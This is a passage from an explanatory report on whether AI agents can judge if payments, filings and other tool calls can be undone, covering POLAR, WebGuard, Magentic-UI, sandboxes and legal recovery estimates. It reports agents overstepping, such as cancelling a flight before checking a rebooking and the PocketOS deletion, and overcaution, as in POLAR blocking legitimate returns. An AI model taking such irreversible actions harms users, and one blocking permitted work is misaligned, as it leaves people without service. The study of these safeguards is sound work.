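A small share of calls can cause most of the harm. Suppose Pellow's agent makes 1,000 calls, of which eight are irreversible, and 1% of each kind are mistaken. If a reversible mistake costs £1 to fix and an irreversible one costs £5,000, the expected losses are about £10 from the 992 reversible calls and £400 from the other eight. The irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total but cause about 98% of the expected loss. The amounts are invented, but Pellow's announcement alone cost it a fifth of its sales. Anthropic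 similarly says that a single error can have significant consequences even when risky actions are rare.

The share of irreversible calls may also have changed since February. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. This suggests the old figure is a poor guide to how agents work now, but it doesn't provide a new one, because many of these changes are easy to undo.

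### One payment tool, several answers

Suppose a payment company offers agents a single "send payment" tool that British and American businesses can use on several payment rails. Under MCP, the tool would have one set of hints. Waghmare and Sufi's classes fit its calls roughly as follows.

| Call to the same tool | Who can undo it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| British payment entered on Monday for Friday | The payer, until the end of Thursday | R1 |
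| Duplicate ACH payment | The payer, for five banking days, if the recipient's account has the money | R2 at best, then R3 |
| Immediate payment by Faster Payments | The recipient, or a court | R3 |
| Cryptocurrency sent to an address nobody controls | Nobody | R4 |

A rule based on the inputs could separate some of these calls, because the agent has to specify the payment rail and the date. But the inputs don't show whether the recipient is solvent or controls the address. A class also describes the call at the time the agent makes it, while people usually ask about undoing a payment days later, when the recovery window may have closed.

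The agent may not know whether there is a payment to undo. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the refund is a new mistake. A label showing that refunds are available wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would also need a reliable way to check whether the payment had gone through.

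MCP's developers know that fixed labels are limiting. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists labels that change between calls as an open question and mentions a draft proposal for checks before a call. An agent could use such a check to learn which rail a payment will use and when the payment becomes final. The check still wouldn't cover a payer's legal claim against the recipient, because the payment company has no reason to know about it. The research system POLAR instead searches, before allowing a call, for a sequence of actions that would undo it.

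### One filing tool, several answers

A tool that files documents with courts is harder to label, because filings differ in how far they can be undone. The lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* withdrew their motion before the judge ruled on it, although he still fined them. Mrs Williams's solicitors couldn't undo her divorce two days after a portal granted it. The motion and the divorce filing were both made in existing cases, and a general tool called "file document" could have sent either.

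Reversibility Classes rates deliberately delivering content to outsiders as R4. Read literally, that covers every court filing, since a filing is meant to put a document before a court and usually an opponent. An agent would then have to treat the motion and the divorce alike. But if a change only incidentally notifies someone, its rating depends on whether the change itself is recoverable. On that reading the motion might be R2 and the divorce R4, but somebody would have to work this out from the law. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between the two readings needs clearer guidance.

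A rule could at least identify applications for a final divorce order by the type of form, but it would also need the wedding date, because an application filed a day too early has a different legal status from one filed on time. The correct label for that early application changed in 2024, when the High Court held that the resulting divorces were voidable rather than void. The form and the portal had not changed, so a developer's existing label would have stayed wrong until someone updated it.

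## Can software work out before acting whether an action can be reversed?

Software could work out whether each call can be reversed just before the agent makes it. A label that a developer wrote in advance can't reflect which payment rail a particular call uses or what a court has decided since. Researchers have tried having software search for an undo plan, learn from experience, ask a language model, or test the action in a copy of the system.

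### Searching for an undo plan

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. It treats a state as the set of facts that are currently true. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe each action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. If *a*[*s*] is the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, and π is the sequence of further actions, the condition is:

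π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Faber and his co-authors focus on a stricter version, uniform reversibility, in which the same π must undo the action for every state where the action is possible.

Suppose Pellow's website has an "archive" command that takes a product listing off the site, whether the listing was published or a draft. Publishing the listing again undoes the command if it was published before, and returning it to draft undoes the command if it was a draft. The command can be reversed from either state, but no single plan works for both. Because archived listings look the same whatever they were before, the software can choose the right plan only if it saved the earlier state. If the website had a separate command that archived only published listings, "publish" would always undo it.

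Software can easily check a proposed undo plan by working through its steps, but finding one can be hard. Faber and colleagues note that even the simplest version of the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. For an agent with a dozen tools, the bigger obstacle is probably that the search covers only the actions and facts that somebody has written down. Few descriptions of a payment tool, for example, include whether the supplier is solvent enough to refund the money.

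The basic definition also ignores cost and assumes that every action has only one possible outcome. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, drop both simplifications. In their example, a shopping agent has an item in its cart and places the order. Each step costs 1, except that returning an item costs 10. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the same recovery costs 12. But the item may sell out before the agent can put it back, and the agent then has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

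Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone if the worst-case cost of recovery is small, and might otherwise need a person's approval. Under that rule, the agent could add an item to the cart, which costs at most 1 to undo, but would have to ask before ordering.

The cost is unlimited only because the definition requires a return to the exact starting state, with the item back in the cart. The customer in Ohio who regrets her $640 dinner set doesn't want it back in her cart. If the aim were only to get rid of the order, the recovery cost would be 1 before shipping and 10 afterwards, with no risk of an endless search. Changing the definition of recovery in this way affects the result more than any improvement in the search could.

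The researchers also tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, looking for undo plans that work from every state. They found a possible way to undo 900 actions, but could put an upper limit on the number of steps for only 383. For another 506, the plan was sure to succeed eventually but might take any number of attempts. All but two of those 506 came from a single problem, so the proportion is a poor guide to other problems. The researchers proved that 158 actions were irreversible and could not settle the remaining 813.

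"Sure to succeed eventually" depends on the assumption that an action repeated often enough will produce every possible outcome. That is plausible for an item that keeps going in and out of stock, but it describes courts poorly, since Mrs Williams's solicitors could not have reversed her divorce by applying to the same judge every week.

### Learning what can be undone

Software that learns from experience doesn't need a written list of actions and their effects. A robot learns a task by attempting it many times, and somebody usually has to put everything back between attempts. To reduce this work, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained one policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, to do the task and another to restore the starting position. The reset policy also learned to estimate how well it would do from any given state. If that estimate was too low for the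 state the robot was about to enter, the robot stopped. This reduced both manual resets and actions that left the robot unable to return.

In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues instead used the order of events to estimate reversibility. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes their method as training a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. In recordings of a kitchen, for example, plates would break but never become whole again. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the method looks only within a fixed period, so it can miss a slow reversal, and that it applies one threshold to very different situations.

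Neither method can be trained by experimenting with real payments or courts. A reset policy learns what it can't undo partly by trying and failing, and Pellow can't pay strangers thousands of times to find out which of them return the money. A classifier could in principle learn the order of events from existing bank records, but those would be misleading. Most payments have no refund after them because nobody wanted one, so the classifier could easily learn to treat refunds as impossible. A short observation period would also miss slow recoveries such as Citibank's, which got the last of its money back after 28 months.

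### How POLAR scores a tool call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) returns to the search for an undo plan and applies it to language-model agents. Before the agent makes a call that would change something, the system checks that call.

POLAR relies on hand-written relations for each tool. Each relation has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which shows how confident its author is in it.

| Relation | What it means | Airline example | Score |
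|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool restores the exact earlier value | None | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a booking | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | A further action makes up for the effect at a known loss | Changing flights and paying the difference in fare | *w* × (1 − loss weight) |
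| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool sends something outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

POLAR also keeps a description of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls the agent has actually made. This matters because an agent can be wrong about what it has done, as Lobstar Wilde was about its tokens. POLAR uses the description to check conditions, such as whether a booking can still be changed. It doesn't simulate the full state that would follow the action.

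The search works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for a way to undo each one. The score for the whole undo plan π is the score of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete plan or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose Pellow's agent wants to order clay that the seller will take back for a fee. Whoever wrote the relation is fairly sure the cancellation works and sets *w* at 0.95. The fee gets a loss weight of 0.20. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76, so POLAR refuses the order. With a loss weight of 0.10, the score would be 0.855 and POLAR would allow the order.

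The formula combines the size of a loss and the author's uncertainty into one score. A score of 0.76 could mean that Pellow will certainly lose about a quarter, or that the author has some doubts about a free cancellation. An owner might well want to approve one of these in advance but not the other. The score also doesn't change with the size of the order, although a 20% fee matters far more on a £50,000 order than on £50 of clay.

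Scoring a plan by its lowest-scoring step prevents several easily reversed steps from hiding one that can't be reversed, but it lets small losses accumulate. Ten cancellations that each score 0.81 pass just as one would, even if the ten fees total more than the single fee POLAR refused. The system adds up the losses only to choose between plans that have already passed.

### POLAR's results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that Waghmare and Sufi also used. They attempted 150 runs for each combination, with and without POLAR. The table shows, to two decimal places, how much POLAR changed the average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

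| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations, but some of the changes are too small to be sure of. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task that finished without technical errors both times, four gains and four losses were clearly different from zero.

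The two models that did best on airline tasks without POLAR, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with it on both airline and retail tasks. All six models tested are small or old by current standards, so this is discouraging for anyone who wants to use POLAR with a better agent. A strong agent makes fewer bad changes for the gate to stop, but the gate still blocks some of its good ones.

The problem is clearest in retail, where the actions POLAR refused most often were returns and exchanges, because its author had classed them as having external side effects. A return undoes a purchase, so POLAR was stopping agents from reversing transactions on the ground that the reversals were themselves irreversible.

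The gains on airline tasks may not come from the search for undo plans. When the researchers switched off every relation except exact inverse, POLAR refused almost every change, because no airline tool has an exact inverse. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The difference is well within the margin of error, and each version had its own baseline, but the experiment gives no evidence that the full system did better than stopping a weak agent from changing things.

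The loss weights mattered little in the researchers' tests. Qwen3-8B's result moved by at most 0.053 across 58 combinations of weights. The threshold could matter more. In a separate log of 996 decisions for which the search had at least one undo plan to consider, every decision had a plan scoring at least 0.50. All of the retail decisions had a plan scoring at least 0.80, but only 37% of the airline decisions did.

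Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. A run that cancels the wrong passenger's flight and a run that does nothing can both fail the task, but only the first leaves somebody without a seat. Success doesn't rule out harm either. According to *Always-On Agents*, agent benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later turns out to be out of date. Measuring prevented harm would require labelling each of POLAR's 1,745 refusals as stopping a harmful action or a legitimate one, which nobody has done.

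### Language models as judges

Kang and his colleagues also tried a critic, a language model that reasoned about what the user intended before allowing a change. POLAR earned a higher reward than the critic for all six models on airline tasks, but on retail and telecoms tasks it earned a lower one in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and domain. The critic's advantage there is understandable, because when a customer wants to return a kettle, knowing that she asked for this is more useful than knowing whether anyone could undo it.

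A model can also judge an action's consequences directly. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, July 2025), trained people labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, while high-risk actions, such as deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences.

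GPT-4o was the most accurate model without special training, but chose the right label only 57.5% of the time. The leading models generally caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Extra reasoning made models more accurate overall but worse at spotting high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labelled examples helped much more, raising its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. On kinds of website it hadn't seen in training, it caught only 67% of high-risk actions.

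Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but their mistakes are still instructive. Some classified a button by its name, treating "Checkout" as a completed purchase when it only led to the next page. Others rated every step of a passport application as high-risk, although nothing happens until the applicant presses "Submit". Zheng and colleagues also count booking a test drive as high-risk, though most people could cancel one with a phone call. Scores against their labels therefore measure how well a model predicts consequences in general, not specifically how well it identifies what can be undone.

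Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (July 2025) uses a language model only for doubtful cases. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an "always" action, such as uploading a file, and takes "never" actions, such as scrolling, without asking. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, the model decides whether to ask. This avoids running the model on every scroll but still relies on it for the hardest cases, since a click might only open a menu or might commit the user to a sale.

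Twelve people tried the system, and six of them thought it shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a cart. The participants who mentioned payments wanted to approve them. Zheng and colleagues' labels and Canonaco and colleagues' costs support the six participants' view that the system didn't need to ask about the cart.

A model that checks an agent's actions can use only the information it is given. *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop computers, instructs such a model to block plans that could cause irreversible or hard-to-recover harm the user hasn't clearly accepted. The model gets the task, the proposed actions and a view of the screen, which could be enough to recognise a command that erases a folder. But a view of Citibank's loan software on 11 August 2020 would have shown a payment awaiting approval and nothing about what the lenders would do with the money.

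Newer tests measure whether agents stop in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) contains 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, for example because two documents contradict each other. It must get both right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, with 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

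An agent can take a step that is hard to reverse before checking whether it can finish the task. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels first, then finds that it can't make the new booking and reports the problem, leaving the user with no flight. It could have avoided this by checking for a seat before cancelling, even without knowing the airline's refund rules. Liu and colleagues found that a model's skill at completing tasks did little to predict whether it would hold back when it should, so more capable agents won't necessarily check first.

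### Predicting several steps ahead

Some harm appears only several actions later, so researchers have added models that predict the consequences of a proposed action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven such predictors on office and household tasks. The tests concern violations of safety rules, of which irreversible harm is only one kind.

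The predictors often looked accurate while missing much of the risk, which happens easily when risk is rare. If five steps in a hundred are risky, a model that labels every step safe is right 95% of the time but detects none of the risky ones. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the immediate action. This is a problem for judging reversibility, which depends largely on what happens later. *SafePred* (2026), which describes an earlier system of this kind, says such predictions are limited by the model's reasoning and the safety policy it works from.

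Giving agents a predictor didn't ensure that they used it. GPT-5.6 Terra could consult one at any time, but did so in only a quarter of the office tasks and none of the household ones. When the researchers made the check compulsory, all four agents they tested followed the safety rules better in the office tasks, but the household results were mixed. The compulsory check also used about six times as much computing in the office tasks, measured by the text the models processed.

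Zhao and colleagues then replaced the real predictions with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score in the office tasks rose by 3.5 points out of 100, while its task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they turned the predictions into their opposites, the safety score rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done also breaks few rules, as with POLAR's blanket refusals, so a better safety score after adding a judge is weak evidence that the judge can assess actions accurately.

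### Rehearsing the action in a sandbox

Software can run an action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes don't affect the real one, instead of predicting what the action will do. Zhao and his colleagues did this with each action Qwen3.5-27B proposed in the office tasks, and showed the agent the result before it acted for real. The agent's safety score was 84.7, compared with 76.8 without any help and 85.1 with ordinary predictions, so seeing an action's actual result was no better than having a model predict it. The sandbox checked one action at a time, and the agent still broke rules later in the task.

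Rehearsal is more useful when it tests the undo as well as the action. Waghmare and Sufi ran both in disposable copies and found a gap in Git's documented undo. They repeated the Git and database experiments from scratch and got the same results. An agent's owner could run the same kind of test once for each important tool, and would learn more from it than from the tool's documentation. But people and agents took turns editing in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, so the results don't show what happens when someone is typing during the rollback.

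A sandbox also has to copy the right things. Rehearsing the PocketOS deletion in a faithful copy of Railway's ordinary service would have shown the backups disappearing along with the database, which should have been enough to stop the agent. But it wouldn't have shown the off-site copies from which Railway later restored everything, so someone who relied on the rehearsal after the real deletion would have wrongly concluded that the data was lost.

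The delay between a mistake and its discovery is harder to simulate. In a rehearsal, the agent usually tries the undo a few seconds after the action. A simulated ACH system that allows reversals for five banking days would easily return Pellow's double payment, but the company might not notice the real mistake until its accountant checked the books at the end of the month, when the reversal window could already have closed.

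Outsiders' reactions are even harder for software to predict. Zhai and colleagues observe that software can always roll back an agent's own context but only some of its changes to the world. A sandbox makes those changes look easier to reverse than they are, because it contains nobody who could act on what they see. If the OBR's developer had rehearsed uploading the forecast in a sandbox, the test would have shown one new file on a server and a delete command that removed it, but no journalists would have been there to guess the link.

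Developers can add simulated people, as τ²-bench does with its customers, but those people behave the way their designers expect. A developer building a sandbox for Citibank in July 2020 would probably have included lenders who returned a mistaken payment when the bank asked, but many of the real lenders refused when Citibank later made such a payment.

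## How could an agent estimate whether the law or an institution will allow a reversal?

To judge whether Pellow could recover its second £4,800 payment, a lawyer would find the rules on mistaken payments, check that Pellow was still in time to use them, and estimate how the supplier would react. An AI agent could do much the same before it pays. Some steps only require finding a rule, while others require predicting what a bank, a judge or a stranger will do.

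### The steps

| Step | Pellow's duplicate payment | Look-up or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the legal act and the law that governs it | A transfer between two British companies, under English law | Look-up, unless the parties are in different countries and haven't chosen a law |
| Find the remedy | The bank's recovery process, or a claim for repayment | Look-up |
| Check the grounds, the deadline and who may apply | The bank's process may not cover a supplier Pellow meant to pay. Pellow can bring the claim itself, normally for six years | Mostly look-up |
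| Ask whether the decision is automatic or discretionary | The supplier must repay, but Pellow may need a court to make it | Look-up, but how someone will use a discretion is a prediction |
| Ask who will have relied on the act | The supplier may have spent the money in the honest belief that it was owed | Prediction |
| Estimate cost and delay | Court fees are public, but the supplier's speed is unknown | Look-up for fees, prediction for delay |

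Even a look-up can go wrong when an agent has to match a rule to the facts. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against British financial firms, considered the case of Mrs L, who wanted £4,000 back. Barclays told her that the name on the receiving account had matched the one she expected, so the payment was "out of scope" for a recall. The bank took the recovery process to be for people who have paid an unintended recipient and can't deal with them directly. On that reading, Pellow's duplicate payment wouldn't qualify either, because Pellow knows its supplier and can telephone them, so an agent that looked no further than the recovery process would choose the wrong remedy.

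A "no" at one step rules out only that remedy, so the agent should go back and try the next one, which for Pellow is the claim for repayment.

Sometimes a rule already takes reliance into account, so the agent has less to predict. Australia's code for electronic payments treats a mistaken payment differently depending on whether the payer reports it within 10 business days, within seven months or later. *Review of the ePayments Code* (2021), by ASIC, the country's financial regulator, explains that later reports involve more steps because returning the money can become harder on the recipient over time. The agent can look up the three periods without knowing anything about the recipient.

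### Expected unrecovered loss

The answers can go into a rough estimate of what a mistake would cost. Four things have to happen before money comes back: someone notices the error in time, the error qualifies for the remedy, whoever decides grants it, and someone collects the money. The chance of recovery, *p*, is the product of the four chances, each given that the earlier ones have happened:

*p* = P(noticed) × P(qualifies, if noticed) × P(granted, if it qualifies) × P(collected, if granted)

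Let *L* be the loss if nothing comes back, *r* the share of it that a successful reversal restores, and *c* the cost of trying. The expected unrecovered loss, *U*, is the average loss that remains after the best available attempt to undo the action, including the cost of the attempt:

*U* = *L*(1 − *pr*) + *c*

Suppose an agent mistakenly pays $1,000. Trying to reverse the payment costs $20, and a successful reversal recovers the full amount. The table compares a card purchase with an instant payment to a stranger, using illustrative probabilities.

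| | Card purchase | Instant payment to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qualifies | 0.8 | 1 |
| Granted | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Collected | 1 | 0.7 |
| *p* | 0.648 | 0.189 |
| *U* | $1,000 × 0.352 + $20 = $372 | $1,000 × 0.811 + $20 = $831 |

For the instant payment, *U* depends most on the chance that the recipient and their bank agree to return the money. If agreement were certain, *U* would fall from $831 to $390. Making sure that somebody noticed the error would lower it by only $21.

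For the card purchase, the most important input is whether the error qualifies. If it were certain to qualify, *U* would fall from $372 to $210. Being certain that the error would be noticed, or that the bank would decide in the cardholder's favor, would reduce *U* only to $300. Whether the error qualifies is also the input an agent is most likely to get badly wrong. The chance of qualifying might be 0.8 for goods that never arrive, but only 0.1 if the agent ordered the wrong dinner set and the seller delivered it as ordered. With a chance of 0.1, *p* would be 0.081 and *U* would be $939, which is higher than for the payment to a stranger. The agent therefore has to estimate *U* for each kind of mistake it might make, rather than use one figure for all card payments.

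The conditions "if noticed" and "if granted" also matter. Suppose recipients still have the money in 90% of cases when the payer complains the same day, but in only 30% after a month. Averaging the two rates would mislead a company that checks its account once a month.

The formula slightly overstates the loss, by $2 in each example, because it includes *c* even when nobody notices the mistake and so nobody tries to reverse it. More seriously, it omits distress and any harm done while the owner waits. Citibank eventually recovered its money from Revlon's lenders, so *r* was close to 1 and the formula would show little loss beyond legal costs, but a smaller payer might not have survived the 28-month wait. An owner could add the cost of borrowing to *c*, but the harm from a missed payroll or a month of worry is hard to quantify.

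The formula also uses an average, so it treats a 1% chance of losing £100,000 the same as a certain loss of £1,000. A company of eight might reasonably fear the first more. And *L* includes only the losses the owner counts, so it can easily omit a customer's losses from the mistake.

### How often do reversals succeed?

Real rates would be better than invented ones, but they vary widely with the rule behind them. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has a mechanism for returning money after fraud or an operational failure. It recovered on average 9.3% of the contested value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED)*. Banks could block money only in the first account that received it, and fraudsters quickly spread it to others. Britain's mandatory scheme for victims of payment scams returned 86% of losses, according to the consumer organisation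 Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded*.

The main difference between the two countries is that British banks have to reimburse the victim themselves, even if the stolen money has gone, while the Brazilian mechanism returned what was left in the account. British fraudsters are probably no slower at moving money, but the British rule raises the chance of collection in the formula to nearly 1.

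Neither the 86% nor the 9.3% figure applies to an agent's honest mistake. The British scheme covers only fraud, and Brazil's mechanism excludes payments sent to the wrong person through the payer's own error, such as a mistyped key, according to the news site Itabira Online. The owner's chance of qualifying under either is therefore zero.

Even a prompt request may fail when a British payer can only ask for the money back. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, TSB started a recall for Mr J within the 48 hours the banks' process allows. The recipient's bank replied that the account didn't hold enough money.

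### Who gets counted

Success rates usually cover people who have already passed some earlier steps. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, which the FBI calls a 58% success rate. But the FBI received over a million complaints that year about crimes that cost some $21 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so the team froze about 3% of the total reported losses.

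For someone who has just discovered a fraudulent bank transfer, 58% is probably too high, because the team presumably takes cases where it has a chance of freezing something. But 3% is probably too low, because the total includes losses that no bank could have frozen, such as cryptocurrency. Freezing money is also only a step towards returning it, and the 58% doesn't show how much money victims got back.

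Chargeback figures differ for a similar reason. Chargebacks911's *How to Win a Chargeback* puts the average seller's success at about 45% of the disputes it answers, while an industry figure in FF News puts sellers' average recovery at 20% of what buyers dispute. Both could be right, because sellers don't answer every dispute. Chargebacks911 advises them to accept the loss if they have no evidence or the amount is small.

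These figures imply that buyers win about 55% of the disputes that sellers contest and about 80% of all disputes. An agent deciding whether to buy something doesn't know whether the seller would contest a dispute. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, and its competitor Chargeflow warns that there is no properly sourced industry-wide win rate. Chargeflow recommends comparing disputes with the same reason code on the same network, which is good advice for an agent too.

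Published judgments are an even less representative sample. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026), a study of legal deadlines, notes that a case about a time limit is more likely to be reported if the claim was late. An agent that learned from those cases would overestimate how often claims are late. Similarly, the lack of a reported precedent for undoing the divorce in *Williams v Williams* was good evidence about the law but a poor measure of how often judges grant requests to set orders aside, because unopposed requests rarely lead to published judgments.

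Official statistics avoid some of this by counting every case. Zhyrko and her co-authors cite figures from a British immigration tribunal, where late or invalid cases made up 3% of those concluded in 2023/24 but 9% in the first three months of 2026. An agent using the older figure would underestimate the recent share by a factor of three. Even the newer figure doesn't show how many late applicants could have obtained an extension.

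These rates cover only problems that somebody has already noticed, so none helps estimate the first chance in the formula, which is the chance that somebody notices. Pellow's owner could measure that by sending a few small duplicate payments to a second company account and counting the days until the accountant asks about them.

The cost of attempting a reversal is easier to find, but much of it may fall on other people. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025* estimates that an American card issuer spends $9.08 to $10.32 processing each disputed transaction. A customer who spends half an hour on a dispute form doesn't pay that amount. If agents bought carelessly because disputes cost their owners little, banks and sellers would pay for it.

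How long a reversal will take is harder to estimate because it depends on whether anyone objects. If the recipient of a misdirected British payment disputes its return, the payer's bank should report the outcome within 15 business days, according to Which?'s *How do I get my money back*. After that, the payer may have to complain or go to court, which could take months.

### Can a language model find the right rule?

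Language models have improved quickly at legal research, but their answers still leave things out. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the elements each answer needed. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every element and its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly.

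As of 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Vals AI's live *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard, at 55.8%. Three other models were within half a point.

This standard is strict, since an agent doesn't need every supporting authority to decide whether it can cancel an order. Partial credit, under which Opus 4.8 scored 85%, is too generous because the missing element could be the exception that prevents the cancellation. It may be more useful to know that, across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the elements the lawyers had weighted most heavily.

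The results also show where an agent should be least confident. Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7% when it had to answer without tools, so an agent shouldn't rely on its memory of the law. On average, the models got 20.4% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several authorities, and 29.9% when they didn't. Family law was the hardest area, at 14.9%. The best model in that area scored 45.5% in November, though on just 22 questions. An agent handling a divorce therefore needs more supervision than one checking a health regulation, where the average was 44.2%.

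A model is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer task. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests models on work such as reviewing the contracts in a company takeover. In November 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but got only 20.8% of the tasks entirely right. Those figures roughly match what would happen if each task had 27 independent requirements, since 0.944^27 is about 0.21. An estimate of reversibility has the same weakness, because a mistake at any step can make it wrong.

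When Drozdov and colleagues had lawyers grade the same answers, the lawyers agreed on about 83% of the individual elements. This suggests that some of the models' apparent errors are debatable, but it doesn't show how well lawyers would have answered the questions.

Benchmark questions also come with the relevant facts already selected. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often describe their problem in everyday words or start from a popular misconception, and that a model may build its answer on the mistake. If Pellow's owner tells her agent that "we have 14 days to cancel anything bought online", the agent shouldn't rely on that, because the rule doesn't protect companies. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can check its own records to see exactly what it bought and when, but those records won't show whether the seller is about to go bankrupt.

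### Working out the deadline

Deadlines look like the easiest part of this estimate to automate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, yet describes calculating a deadline as purely algorithmic. For example, a short program can apply the German rules that a period triggered by an event starts the next day and that a deadline falling on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day.

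Zhyrko and her co-authors found that language models can get a legal deadline wrong and can also contradict their own working. They gave the models British employment judgments with the answers removed. A dismissed employee typically has three months less a day to bring a claim, and the clock pauses during a compulsory attempt at conciliation. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, got the exact deadline in three of six cases. In two of its seven answers, its working showed that the claim was late but its final answer was that the claim was in time. Across three GPT models, six of 21 answers had this contradiction and none had the reverse. This is the more dangerous error for an agent, because it would treat a recovery window as open after it had closed.

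The researchers then had a model extract the dates and used ordinary code to do the counting. They created 427 test cases by changing the dismissal dates. In the cases that both methods answered, the code was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a small model answering directly. But the code gave no answer in a third of the cases. If those count as errors, its accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below the small model's 64.6%. The 427 cases also came from only six judgments, so the percentages are less precise than the number of cases suggests.

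For setting permissions, declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer, because the agent can then ask a person. The code usually declined because it couldn't tell which event started the time limit. In a small separate trial, a lawyer found that the tool had counted from the date of a decision when the law required counting from the date someone was notified of it. Pellow's agent could easily make a similar mistake with a contract that allows cancellation within 30 days of "acceptance" if the order, the seller's confirmation and the delivery have different dates.

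The agent also needs the version of the rule that was in force on the relevant date. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute applied on a given date, and the best model was right about 61% of the time. On two kinds of question about whether a time limit had expired, the best scores were 77% and 83%. The models had no database to consult. A good database should largely solve the problem of finding the right version, but it would help less in deciding which event started a time limit.

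These results suggest dividing the work. A model can read the documents and propose the starting event, a database with dated entries can supply the rule, and a program can count the days. If the model finds two plausible starting events, the safe choice is to use the earlier deadline or ask.

### Several laws, changing laws and no law

When a transaction crosses a border, the agent may not know which law a court would apply. If only one law can apply, the agent can average the chances of recovery under each law, weighted by how likely each law is to apply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that English law governs a contract and a 40% chance that another law does, and the chance of recovery is 80% under English law and 20% under the other. The combined chance of recovery is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, or 56%. If both laws apply at once, averaging is wrong. For example, publishing Pellow's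 glaze recipe affects its American and European patents separately, so the agent should estimate each loss and add them.

An agent also can't easily tell when a search across many jurisdictions is complete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested research tools on unemployment law in all 50 American states. The best, STARA, was 83% accurate when measured against a US Department of Labor compilation. The researchers then checked the statutes and found that many of STARA's apparent errors were valid provisions that the department had missed, which raised its accuracy to 92%. So when even an official list omits a remedy, that is only weak evidence that the remedy doesn't exist.

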